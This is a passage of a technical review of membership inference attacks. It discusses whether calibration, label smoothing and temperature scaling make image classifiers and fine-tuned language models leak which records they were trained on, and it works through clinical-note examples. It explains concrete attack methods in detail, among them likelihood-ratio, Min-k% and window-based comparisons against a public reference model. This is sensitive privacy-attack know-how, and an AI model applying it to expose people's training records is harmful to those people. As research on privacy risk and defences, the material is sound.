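EfficientNetB0 does not use ReLUs, so the theorem does not apply to it, yet the attack also flagged 91% of its scaled images as training data. The synthetic images are the strongest evidence for the argument, because a generator can produce an unlimited number of them and the attack flagged more than half. The house numbers are the weakest evidence, because ResNet-18 was usually not confident enough about them to cause a false positive. Among real photographs, the attack made most of its mistakes on pictures of things the networks were trained to recognize, such as cats.

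On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the same attack identified 92% of ResNet-18's members. But if only 1% of candidates were members, about 2% of the images it flagged would be members. This is because the attack mostly detected near-certain predictions, which the network also made on many new images. On Stanford Dogs, the non-members the attack wrongly flagged had an average top probability of 99.85%, compared with 75.8% for those it correctly rejected.

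### What happened when the networks became less overconfident

The false alarms show that these attacks are unreliable. To show that calibration makes them more reliable, Hintersdorf and colleagues retrained the networks with label smoothing. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton had found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that this technique improves both calibration and accuracy. The smoothed targets for ResNet-50 assigned the correct breed a probability of about 90%. The attacker's shadow model used the same smoothing.

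They compared this with three other changes. The Laplace approximation replaces the weights of the last layer with a range of plausible weights and averages the predictions over it, which lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A temperature of 10 flattens all the probabilities. L2 regularization penalises large weights during training. The results for ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs were:

| ResNet-50 model | Test accuracy | ECE | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, top three |
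|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.69% | 25.09% | 78.22% | 78.12% | 78.29% |
| Label smoothing | 64.65% | 5.80% | 85.41% | 85.63% | 86.24% |
| Laplace approximation | 59.62% | 5.63% | 77.96% | 78.15% | 78.38% |
| Temperature of 10 | 59.69% | 51.03% | 60.84% | 69.80% | 79.60% |
| L2 regularization | 48.15% | 11.86% | 61.40% | 61.84% | 61.86% |

Label smoothing cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than three quarters and raised the AUROC of every attack by at least seven points. Overfitting, in the usual sense of higher accuracy on training images than on new ones, cannot explain the stronger attacks. Smoothing narrowed that accuracy gap from 39 points to 35, and a narrower gap normally goes with weaker attacks.

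The improvement came from fewer false alarms, as the argument predicts. The highest-probability attack identified slightly fewer training images than before (82% instead of 84%), but the share of new images it wrongly labeled as training images fell from 39% to 24%. Among the new images that the top-three attack labeled correctly, average confidence dropped from 75% to 48%. In the standard model, confidence clustered near 100% for both training images and new images. Smoothing lowered confidence more for the new images and roughly doubled the distance between the two distributions.

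ResNet-18 gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. Its ECE fell from 24.0% to 13.3%, and the AUROC of the entropy attack rose from 76.5% to 87.0%. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that a developer has to trade calibration against privacy. That conclusion calls for caution, because in their own results the Laplace approximation improved ResNet-50's calibration just as much without making the attacks more effective.

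These attacks were unreliable even against the smoothed networks. If 1% of the candidates were members, the highest-probability attack on the smoothed ResNet-18 would be correct about 4% of the time when it labeled a candidate a member, up from 2%.

### How smoothed labels can mark the training data

Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020) had already noticed that label smoothing can help an attacker, and they had a more specific explanation than lower confidence on new images. In *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, they tested eight methods of reducing overfitting against two attacks. The first classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. The second trains a classifier on the model's output probabilities.

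On CIFAR-100, the label smoothing setting that gave the best accuracy cut the loss attack's advantage from 69 points to about 47 but raised the trained attack's advantage from 50 points to about 79. An auditor who ran only the loss attack would have concluded that smoothing protected the training data.

Kaya and colleagues, and later Chen and Pattabiraman, suggest that the network overfits the smoothed targets. At this setting, the target for a photograph of a wolf gives "wolf" about 50% and each of the other 99 classes about 0.5%. After enough training, the network reproduces that pattern on the wolf photographs it trained on. For a new photograph of a wolf, it might give "fox" 8% and "tractor" almost nothing, because a wolf looks more like a fox than a tractor. An attacker can therefore identify training images by how evenly the network spreads probability across the wrong classes. The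 loss attack misses this because it uses only the probability of the right class.

They also measured how far an image has to change before the network becomes confident about it. On CIFAR-100, this distance was on average 86% shorter for training images than for new ones, both without smoothing and with very strong smoothing. The strong smoothing weakened the loss attack by more than a third, but anyone with access to the network's internals could still tell training images from new ones about as easily as without smoothing.

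Extreme smoothing could defeat the trained attack on easier tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, smoothing strong enough to make the attack fail completely lowered accuracy by 1.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same protection lowered accuracy by about 10%. These settings resemble HAMP's soft labels, and they make a network underconfident rather than well calibrated.

In a follow-up, *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, Kaya and Dumitras (2021) reported that label smoothing "consistently amplifies" the risk. He, Li and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, an independent comparison of nine attacks and six defences. With label smoothing, the accuracy of the best attack, averaged over four network architectures, rose from 0.976 to 0.988 on CIFAR-100, and it also rose on almost all of their other datasets.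 They give much the same explanation as Kaya and Dumitras, which is that the model spreads probability more evenly across the wrong classes for members than for non-members.

The increase on CIFAR-100 is small because the attack had almost no room to improve, but its error rate halved. The test conditions were extreme. The networks had trained on 10,000 images without augmentation (random changes such as cropping or flipping), and they classified every training image correctly but only about a third of new ones. The smoothing was so strong that the correct class had a target of only 20%, so these networks don't represent calibrated ones well.

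A more general result from the same comparison supports the idea that the pattern of the probabilities matters. On CIFAR-10, the success of an attack on the sorted probabilities correlated at 0.99 with the distance between the entropy distributions of members and non-members, but at only 0.76 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Label smoothing can narrow the accuracy gap while widening the entropy gap. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) found in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* that it can also help an attacker reconstruct typical training inputs.

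### Retests with the likelihood-ratio attack

One weakness of the experiments by Hintersdorf and colleagues is that each result comes from a single training run with one random seed, and results can differ between runs. When they applied label smoothing to ResNet-50, false alarms on images with shuffled pixels rose in the run they report but fell in some others. Another weakness is that ResNet-50 may have seen some of the "non-members" before, because it was pre-trained on ImageNet, the source of the Stanford Dogs photographs.

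All the networks were also heavily overfitted. Hintersdorf and colleagues reply that better-tuned networks would be harder to attack, which would strengthen their case. This is a fair answer about the false alarms, but it does not support the claim that calibration exposes members, because that effect might not appear in a less overfitted network.

The most serious gap is the choice of attacks. All three apply one rule to every image, so they cannot allow for images that are easy for any competent network. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attacks on ordinary CIFAR-100 networks, including the highest-probability attack and LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the highest-probability attack found 0.08% of members, slightly worse than guessing, while LiRA found 25.7%. The highest-probability attack also did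 worst on the images that the networks had memorised most, which are the ones most at risk.

Many false alarms may reflect a weak attack more than a safe network. LiRA adjusts for easy images and converts probabilities to log-odds, which separates 99.9% from 99.99% clearly, at 6.9 and 9.2. A network can therefore be almost certain about every image and still leak which ones it was trained on, if the attacker receives its probabilities to enough decimal places.

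Li and colleagues then used LiRA to retest label smoothing. They trained 128 networks for each method, attacked ten of them and used the rest as shadow models. They randomly cropped and flipped the training images for all the networks, which is closer to normal practice than the earlier experiments were.

| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
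| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.8% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 92.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-100, label smoothing | 72.2% | 39.2% |

The differences in leakage are several times larger than the typical variation between the ten targets, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Smoothing also increased the leak on SVHN, a set of house-number images with ten classes, like CIFAR-10, so the number of classes alone does not determine whether smoothing increases or reduces the leak. With the highest-probability attack, smoothing appeared to increase the leak on all three datasets, as in the earlier work, but Li and colleagues reject the claim that it always does.

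However, their CIFAR-10 result may be too reassuring. LiRA uses only the probability of the correct class, so it would miss any trace that smoothing leaves in the probabilities of the other classes. They also did not report calibration error, so the retest can show only how label smoothing affects the leak.

Li and colleagues got a different result with distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another network. These targets are not uniform, so a wolf photograph can have a higher target for "fox" than for "tractor". On CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy to 72.6% and reduced the share of members found to 28.7%. But Kaya and colleagues found that mild distillation strengthened the trained attack by 24% on the same dataset, so it is not a reliable defence.

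Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues accept that overconfidence can produce false alarms, but their results contradict the broader claim that reducing it increases the leak. They trained networks with combinations of dropout (randomly switching off units), stronger weight penalties and more varied image augmentation to make them less overconfident on their training records. This significantly weakened the LiRA attack without reducing accuracy. The attack's success closely followed the ratio of the loss on new records to the loss on training records, which a developer can calculate without running an attack.

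## Why the two views can both be right

The two groups measure calibration on different records. Zhu and colleagues look at how much confidence models gain on a record by training on it, while Hintersdorf and colleagues calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) on test images only. A developer can improve one of these numbers without improving the other, so reducing the confidence gain can weaken an attack even though reducing the test ECE can strengthen it.

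Suppose two hospital models each make correct predictions for 75% of new patients, with an average confidence of 75%. On the patients they were trained on, the first model's confidence averages 76% and the second's averages 97%. Both can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on new patients, but the second leaks far more about who was in its training data.

### Calibrated on which records?

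Zhu and colleagues assume that models trained without a record give its correct label the true probability on average. Under this assumption, a relative calibration error of zero means by definition that the two confidence distributions are identical, so an attacker can only guess. The assumption also rules out the case that matters to Hintersdorf and colleagues, a model that is overconfident about records it never trained on.

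ECE on the training records is different again. Suppose half of all patients with exactly Anna's blood values respond to treatment, and Anna did. A model that has memorised her outcome gives "responds" a probability of 100%. This adds nothing to the training ECE because Anna did respond, but Zhu and colleagues would record a large error because the true probability is 50%.

Networks usually have a low ECE on their training records. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) found values close to zero across many architectures and model sizes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell synthetic images of cars and trucks apart. Early in training, its ECE was below 5% on both training and new images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the new ones. Later, it fitted the training images almost perfectly and became nearly certain about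 everything. Its ECE approached zero on training images but rose almost to its error rate on new ones.

| Measure | Records covered | Confidence compared with | What zero means for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative calibration error | One record, in models trained on it | True probability of its label | No gain in average confidence from training on the record, if models trained without it are calibrated |
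| ECE on new records | Non-members | Share of correct answers | Nothing, unless confidence on members is also known |
| ECE on training records | Members | Share of correct answers | Confidence on members matches training accuracy, even if that accuracy comes from memorisation |

### How honest confidence reveals the accuracy gap

Now suppose a model is calibrated on members and on non-members separately. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy in each group:

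average confidence on members = training accuracy

average confidence on non-members = test accuracy

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the gap in average confidence equals the gap in accuracy. A model that is right more often on its training records must also be more confident about them, or its confidence would be inaccurate for at least one group.

An attacker can exploit this gap without knowing any correct labels. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analysed an attack that calls a record a non-member with a probability proportional to the model's loss on it. The same idea works with confidence. If the model reports 97%, the attacker says "member" with a probability of 97%. The true-positive rate is then the average confidence on members, and the false-positive rate is the average confidence on non-members. With equal numbers of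 each,

attack accuracy = ½ · training accuracy + ½ · (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ · (training accuracy − test accuracy)

Hintersdorf and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 98.48% of its training images and 59.69% of new ones. If a network with those accuracies were calibrated on both groups, this attack would be right 69.4% of the time.

The attacker can use a fixed confidence threshold instead of answering at random. Saying "member" with a probability equal to the confidence is the same as picking a threshold at random between 0 and 100% and flagging every record whose confidence is above it. The average over all thresholds is 69.4%, so at least one fixed threshold does as well or better, and the attacker can look for it with shadow models.

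Real models are not perfectly calibrated, and overconfidence can hide the accuracy gap, which weakens the guarantee. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so each percentage point of ECE on either group lowers the guaranteed attack accuracy by at most half a point. The standard ResNet-50 had an ECE of about 25% on new images, so its guarantee would drop to about 57% even if it were perfectly calibrated on its training images.

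But the network's overconfidence did not hide much from the actual attacks. The highest-probability attack was right 72.5% of the time against the overconfident network, more than the 69.4% that calibration on both groups would guarantee. The derivation gives the minimum that calibrated confidence leaks, and miscalibrated confidence can leak more than that.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. The random version of the attack would flag 60% of non-members, so if members were rare, most of the examples it flagged would be non-members.

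### The same leak without a confidence score

An attacker who knows the correct label can do equally well from the model's answers alone, using what *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) calls the gap attack. The attacker labels every misclassified record a non-member and every correctly classified record a member, so the true-positive rate is the training accuracy and the false-positive rate is the test accuracy. The formula and the result for ResNet-50, 69.4%, are the same as before.

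Calibration therefore does not create this part of the leak. If a network reports 99% confidence for every patient, someone who has only the patients' blood tests cannot see its accuracy gap, but anyone who also knows whether the treatment worked can still run the gap attack. Calibrated confidence lets attackers who do not know the outcome achieve the same average success.

An auditor who relied on the three attacks that Hintersdorf and colleagues used would have underestimated the leak from their ResNet-50 trained with L2 regularization. The network classified 74.05% of its training images and 48.15% of new ones correctly, so the gap attack would be right 63% of the time. The three attacks, none of which uses the correct label, were right about 59% of the time. The network was still overconfident on new images by about 12 points, which made its training images harder to recognise from confidence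 alone.

### Two ways to lower the calibration error

A developer can lower ECE on new records by making the model generalise better or by reducing its confidence where it is wrong. These two methods can have opposite effects on an attacker's success.

Carrell and colleagues found that a network's ECE differed less between new and training records than its error rate did. So if the training ECE is near zero and the accuracy gap is small, the network is also well calibrated on new records. They suggest that more data, heavier augmentation and smaller models improve calibration by narrowing the accuracy gap. When that gap is small and the network is well calibrated on both groups, the gap in average confidence is also small, as the overconfidence view predicts.

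The results of Jebreel and Sánchez fit this account. Reducing overfitting weakened the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on a large image collection, weakened it further and improved accuracy. But these changes reduced overfitting and overconfidence together, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the benefit came from calibration.

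Label smoothing worked differently on the dog photographs. Hintersdorf and colleagues report each network's average confidence separately for the new images that an attack flagged and those it did not. Weighting these averages by the share of images in each group gives an overall confidence on new images of 85% for the standard network and 59% for the smoothed one. The smoothed network was right on 65% of new images, so smoothing turned substantial overconfidence into mild underconfidence. The accuracy gap shrank only slightly.

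They do not report average confidence on members, but the smoothed target for the correct breed was about 90%. If members averaged about 99% before smoothing and 90% after it, the gap in confidence grew from 14 points to 31. That would fit their finding that the distance between the two distributions roughly doubled, so this is the case in which calibration exposes members.

### Why a temperature of 10 stopped only some attacks

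Temperature scaling need not change the leak in either direction. An attacker who receives the full list of probabilities at full precision, and knows the temperature T, can undo it by raising every probability to the power T and dividing by the total:

original pᵢ = (scaled pᵢ)ᵀ / Σⱼ (scaled pⱼ)ᵀ

In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 changed three probabilities from 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% to 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. Squaring the new values gives 0.396, 0.053 and 0.020, which add up to about 0.469. Dividing each square by that total gives the original 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

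Any attack on the original model therefore also works on the scaled one, and vice versa. If a hospital chooses a temperature that makes its model's confidence accurate on new patients, the best attack remains exactly as strong as before. This is a counterexample to both views in their general form.

When a service returns only the top score, temperature can change how patients rank by that score if there are three or more classes. Suppose that at a temperature of 2 the model gives one patient 60%, 39% and 1%, and another 60%, 20% and 20%. The top scores are equal, but undoing the temperature raises the first to 70% and the second to 82%. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can change too, even though the full lists contain the same information as before.

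This explains a puzzling result from Hintersdorf and colleagues. With a temperature of 10, their ResNet-50 had an average confidence of about 9% on new images, although it was right on 60% of them, and its ECE was 51%. The temperature weakened the entropy and highest-probability attacks, but the attack that uses the three highest probabilities became slightly stronger.

With 120 breeds, a temperature of 10 gives even very unlikely breeds a noticeable probability. Entropy and the top score then depend heavily on these unlikely breeds, and less on how far the most likely breed is ahead of the next few. The ratios between the three highest probabilities still preserve that information, because the temperature only divides the logarithm of each ratio by ten. A neural network can learn to use these ratios. Hintersdorf and colleagues also suspect that the temperature left the pattern in the top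 three scores intact.

The slight improvement may be due to chance, since each result comes from one run. But a high temperature can make differences easier to see. Two probabilities in a ratio of a million to one would appear as 100.00% and 0.00% after rounding to two decimals. At a temperature of 10 they become about 80% and 20%, so rounding no longer hides the size of the difference.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that higher temperatures weakened threshold attacks on networks for recognising faces and clothing. They note that the leak disappears completely only as the temperature approaches infinity, when every class gets the same probability and the output is useless. Their experiments show that temperature can stop a particular attack, but they don't show that it removes information from the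 full list of probabilities.

### The evidence against a general trade-off

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) argues that uncertainty estimates create more opportunities for attack because they add information to a model's prediction. That is true of extra outputs, which never weaken the best attack because an attacker can always ignore them. But replacing one confidence score with a more accurate one does not necessarily add information about who was in the training data.

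Hintersdorf and colleagues' own results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show no consistent trade-off:

| ResNet-18 model | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | ECE on new images | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4% | 30.6 points | 24.0% | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| Label smoothing | 71.9% | 28.1 points | 13.3% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Laplace approximation | 69.1% | 30.9 points | 8.7% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
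| Temperature of 10 | 69.4% | 30.6 points | 22.0% | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| L2 regularization | 58.0% | 10.4 points | 17.0% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

The Laplace approximation reduced ECE more than label smoothing did, yet the attacks became slightly weaker. On ResNet-50, it also improved calibration without noticeably strengthening the attacks. If calibration on new records were enough to expose members, the attacks should have grown stronger in both cases.

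One possible explanation is that the Laplace approximation lowered confidence on members and non-members alike. That would improve calibration on new images and make the network underconfident on its training images, while largely preserving the ranking the attacks rely on. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured ECE only on test images, so their results cannot confirm this.

L2 regularization reduced both ECE and AUROC, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 12 on the dog photographs. Jebreel and Sánchez weakened LiRA without such a loss, so it is not inevitable. A developer cannot predict from either result what a particular calibration method will do to LiRA, because Hintersdorf and colleagues did not run that attack and Jebreel and Sánchez did not vary calibration separately.

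### What privacy requires

*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that if a model behaves similarly on training and new records, its calibration error is also similar on both. But a model can be well calibrated on both groups and still behave differently on them. For example, a model with 98% confidence and 98% accuracy on training records, and 60% of each on new ones, has no calibration error on either group, yet its confidence is 38 points higher on training records.

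*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) recommends a more direct goal for defences, which is to make the probability of the correct label follow as similar a distribution as possible for members and non-members. This should also narrow the accuracy gap between the two groups. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that gap was only about 2 points, and the best attack beat random guessing by about the same amount.

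Individual records can be exposed even when the model's confidence has a similar distribution on training and non-training data. Suppose training on Anna's record raises the model's confidence on it from 73% to 95%, while training on Ben's lowers it from 95% to 73%. The two patients' values are then 73% and 95% whether the model trained on both records or neither. LiRA tests each record separately, so it could still detect that both were in the training data.

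Yeom and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which a malicious training program uses secret keys to generate artificial inputs and labels for each patient and adds them to the training data. To test whether Anna was in the training data, an attacker with the keys generates her artificial inputs and checks whether the model returns the expected labels. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary patients, so the leak may not show in its accuracy gap or its calibration. In experiments with image networks, the attack identified training members with very little loss of model accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't add such records, but the construction proves that good generalisation alone does not guarantee privacy.

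Anna needs the model to be no more confident about her than it would have been without her record. Strictly, the rest of its output, including on other inputs, should not change noticeably either. Differential privacy limits this change for every record. The requirement does not depend on calibration, because a confidence that would have been the same without her record reveals nothing about her participation, even if it is far too high.

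An experiment could separate the two views by changing calibration while holding training and test accuracy fixed. Researchers would train a few hundred models, each on a random half of the same records, as Knolle and colleagues did with hospital data. They would then apply different calibration methods and select versions with matching accuracy. For each version, they would measure ECE separately on members and non-members, and how much a model's confidence changes when it trains on each record. Finally, they would run LiRA and an attack that uses the full list of probabilities, with shadow models calibrated by the same method.

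If overconfidence causes the leak, the attacks should weaken as the extra confidence on members shrinks, even when ECE on new records stays the same. If overconfidence protects members, the attacks should strengthen as ECE on new records falls. If the argument above is right, neither ECE on members nor ECE on new records will explain much of the attacks' success once the researchers account for how much each record changes the model's output.

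## What token probabilities reveal about a language model's training data

A language model is a classifier that runs once per token, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A clinical note about Anna is therefore hundreds of classification problems, and an attacker who holds the note knows the correct label for each one, because it is the next token in the note.

In experiments by Hintersdorf and colleagues, overconfidence led attacks to mistake new data for training data because the attacks looked for a high top probability, whether or not the answer was right. Attacks on language models instead use the probability of the token that actually comes next. A model that is confidently wrong about a new text gives that token a low probability, which makes the text easier to recognise as new. This weakens the view that overconfidence hides training data.

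### From token probabilities to a membership score

Suppose a clinic takes a public language model and fine-tunes it, meaning that it trains the model further on its own notes. One note contains the sentence "Anna developed hives after her second infusion." The attacker runs the sentence through both the clinic's model and the public original, and records how probable each word was given the words before it. If each word is one token, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

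| Word | Probability, clinic's model | Loss, clinic's model | Probability, public model | Loss, public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| developed | 20% | 1.61 | 22% | 1.51 |
| hives | 5% | 3.00 | 1% | 4.61 |
| after | 60% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.48 |
| her | 30% | 1.20 | 32% | 1.14 |
| second | 10% | 2.30 | 5% | 3.00 |
| infusion | 25% | 1.39 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average | | 1.67 | | 2.17 |

A token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. The simplest membership score is the average loss, which is 1.67 for the clinic's model. A low score suggests that the model trained on the text, but an ordinary sentence has a low loss on any model.

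Another score, Min-k%, averages over only the least likely tokens. For the least likely third of this sentence, "hives" and "second", the average is 2.65. A new text usually contains a few words that the model gives a very low probability, and training on the text tends to raise those probabilities.

A reference-based attack compares the two models by subtracting one average from the other, which gives 0.50 here, or by dividing them. This applies the difficulty adjustment of Watson and colleagues to text. An attacker without a second model can divide the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, because repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict.

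The comparison can still be misleading. More than half of the total difference in the example comes from the word "hives". If the clinic treats many allergic reactions, fine-tuning would make "hives" more likely in any patient's note, so the difference would be weak evidence that the model was trained on Anna's note.

All these attacks need the model's probabilities for a text that the attacker supplies. Anyone can calculate them for a model with downloadable weights. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* that vLLM, a common program for running models as a service, can also return them. An attacker who sees only the text of a model's replies has to use other signals.

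### Weak attacks or a weak leak?

Early results on pretrained models were poor. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of general text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text whose creators set part of it aside for testing, so Duan and colleagues knew which texts were members of the training data.

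On the largest model, average loss had an AUROC of 51.3% over the whole Pile, and the comparison with a reference model had an AUROC of 55.8%. GitHub code was the only kind of text on which any attack exceeded 60%.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the attacks' weak performance. The first is that pretraining uses so much text, and passes over it so few times, that a single document leaves little trace. In a separate set of models trained repeatedly on the same text, the attacks improved steadily with each pass. The second is that non-member texts share wording with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member Wikipedia text also appeared somewhere in the training data. For GitHub the figure was 76.9%, yet the attacks worked best there, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

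The five attacks were also weak. Duan and colleagues left out the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) because it requires training many copies of the target model. Their results could therefore mean that pretrained models leak little, or only that attacks that need less compute fail to detect the leak.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong attack to distinguish between these possibilities. They pretrained more than 4,000 models on subsets of C4, a large collection of web text, and used 128 reference models for each LiRA attack. Doubling that number to 256 raised the AUROC by only 0.2%, so a larger attack of the same kind would have gained little. Each target model was trained for one pass on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which a widely used rule recommends for getting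 the most out of a given amount of computation.

| Parameters | 10 million | 85 million | 140 million | 302 million | 489 million | 604 million | 1,018 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 59.2% | 69.9% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 54.7% | 65.4% | 55.3% |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak. But it did not reach 70% at any size, even though the attacker could train 128 reference models on text from the same pool as the target's. No outsider could do that for a leading commercial model. Hayes and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in this setting.

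The bound may not hold for much larger models. Hayes and colleagues had expected the leak to stay about the same as models and datasets grew together. They have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters, and the results are too irregular to show a trend that could be extended to models hundreds of times larger.

Repeating training data had a clearer effect. The AUROC was 62.0% for a model with 44 million parameters that made one pass over its full training set. It rose to 74.4% when the same kind of model made two passes over half of that set, processing the same total amount of text.

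### How date, wording and fame can imitate a leak

Some studies reported AUROCs of about 80% on pretrained models. Many of them used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. Later articles mention later events, so an attack could succeed by detecting an article's date.

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to remove such clues. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters whose complete training data is public. The researchers matched members and non-members on wording and average length throughout, and on date and quality where the data allowed. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. They then trained a classifier to guess membership from the words of each text, without using the language model.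 Its AUROC was 50%, no better than chance, so the matching had worked.

On these matched texts, the best of 18 attacks averaged an AUROC of 68%. The simple zlib score tied for best, with 59% on pretraining text and 78% on text from a later stage called mid-training. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the carefully selected mathematics problems in mid-training, which were much easier to detect than any other text. When they deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUROCs moved by up to 42 points, which is more than the gap between guessing and the best matched score.

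The benchmark still gives members a single label, whether a text appeared in the training data once or ten thousand times. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used a public index to count the exact copies of each sentence in the pretraining data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Most of the sentences came from the middle of six well-known novels. The non-members were mostly the same kind of sentence with one word changed, such as "said" to "remarked".

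For a model with 1 billion parameters, average loss gave an AUROC of 60% on these sentences. The AUROC was lower for sentences with 100 to 999 copies (57%) than for those with 1 to 9 (66%). On twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, it was 83%, but with so few lines the 95% interval runs from 65% to 98%.

Even the 60% may reflect little memorisation. On average, the models gave the tokens of an original sentence about 1.5 times the probability of those in its altered version. This ratio was about the same for originals with one copy as for those with a hundred, which suggests that the models gave the novelist's choice of word a higher probability without having memorised the sentence. The choice of non-members also affected the AUROC for the famous lines, which rose from 83% to 94% on the same members when Nik Khah replaced the altered lines with newly written prose.

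To avoid comparing different sentences, Nik Khah ran each of 747 sentences through one OLMo 2 model and one Pythia model of similar size. Some sentences were more common in OLMo's training data and others in Pythia's. If repetition in training lowers the loss on a sentence, the model trained on more copies of it should have the lower loss. Within each novel, this held only weakly. The rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relation, so the number of copies accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The effect may be stronger above about a thousand copies, but those sentences are famous and common in both collections, so the comparison can't separate repetition from fame.

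These sentences had only 10 to 16 words, and a longer document gives an attacker more evidence. Even so, these results suggest that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tell from average loss whether one ordinary sentence about Anna was in a large pretraining collection. All the figures are averages, so unusual records could still leak more.

### Fine-tuning on a small private dataset

Fine-tuning removes both obstacles that an attack on pretraining data faces. A clinic may have only 10,000 notes and train on each of them several times. If the clinic started from a public model, the attacker also has an excellent reference, because the public model is the same model just before it trained on the notes.

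Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of eleven datasets, using 10,000 texts and three passes. A classifier given only the words of the texts scored between 49% and 51%, so differences in date or topic do not explain their results. On one dataset, a set of AI-written lessons based on Khan Academy courses, average loss gave an AUROC of 56.8%. Dividing that loss by the reference model's loss raised the AUROC to 70.3%.

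The fine-tuned model had overfitted only slightly by the usual measures. Its typical probability for the next token (the geometric mean, calculated from the average losses that Chen and colleagues report) was 28.7% on the lessons it had trained on and 27.8% on new ones, compared with about 21% on both for the public model. Most of the gain from fine-tuning therefore carried over to new lessons, and less than one percentage point was specific to the training texts. A developer comparing average confidence on the two groups would see almost no difference, yet Chen and colleagues' own attack reached an AUROC of 83.7%.

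Their attack works because it does not average the differences between the two models. In an analysis of 10 million tokens, fine-tuning gave the largest improvements on words typical of the subject, and these improvements were equally common in texts the model had trained on and texts it had not. A few such words can dominate an average, as "hives" did in the example. The most useful evidence came from tokens that the model predicted worse after fine-tuning. Learning a subject's vocabulary takes probability away from other words, and this loss was slightly smaller in texts the model had trained on.

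The attack therefore counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss and ignores the size of the difference. It slides a window along the text and compares the two models' total loss inside it. Anna's sentence has five windows of two words. The clinic's model has the lower loss in all of them except "after her", so the score is 80%. The real attack uses ten window sizes, from 2 to 40 tokens, and averages their scores. When Chen and colleagues used the size of the differences instead of counting, the AUROC fell from 83.7% to 70.5%. Without the reference model, it fell to 56.9%.

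Chen and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 14.6% of members on average, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. But their figures for the individual datasets average closer to 13%, and range from 2.8% on Wikipedia articles to about 20% on AI-written web pages.

The target model mattered even more. On the Khan Academy lessons, the attack found 46.7% of members for Llama-3.2-3B and 56.6% for GPT-J-6B, but only 1.3% for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The attacker also needs a good reference model. When Chen and colleagues attacked Pythia using GPT-J as the reference, the attack's AUROC was 67.3%, slightly lower than that of the simple ratio of average losses.

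In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) tested an attack on medical text. It takes the 20 to 30 tokens in a note to which the fine-tuned model gave the lowest probabilities, and calculates the share to which the public model gave an even lower probability. They reason that both models already predict easy words well, so training on a particular note can change those predictions only a little. In Anna's sentence, the two least likely words are "hives" and "second". Both became more likely after fine-tuning, so the score is 100%.

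They fine-tuned several models for one pass on half of a dataset and used the other half as non-members. The table shows the share of members that each of five attacks found at a false-positive rate of 1%. It includes EZ-MIA, another attack from 2026, which ignores every token the model predicted correctly.

| Attack | Clinical notes, Llama-3.2-1B | Clinical notes, Qwen3-0.6B | Synthetic notes, Llama-3.2-1B | Synthetic notes, Qwen3-0.6B |
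|---|---|---|---|---|
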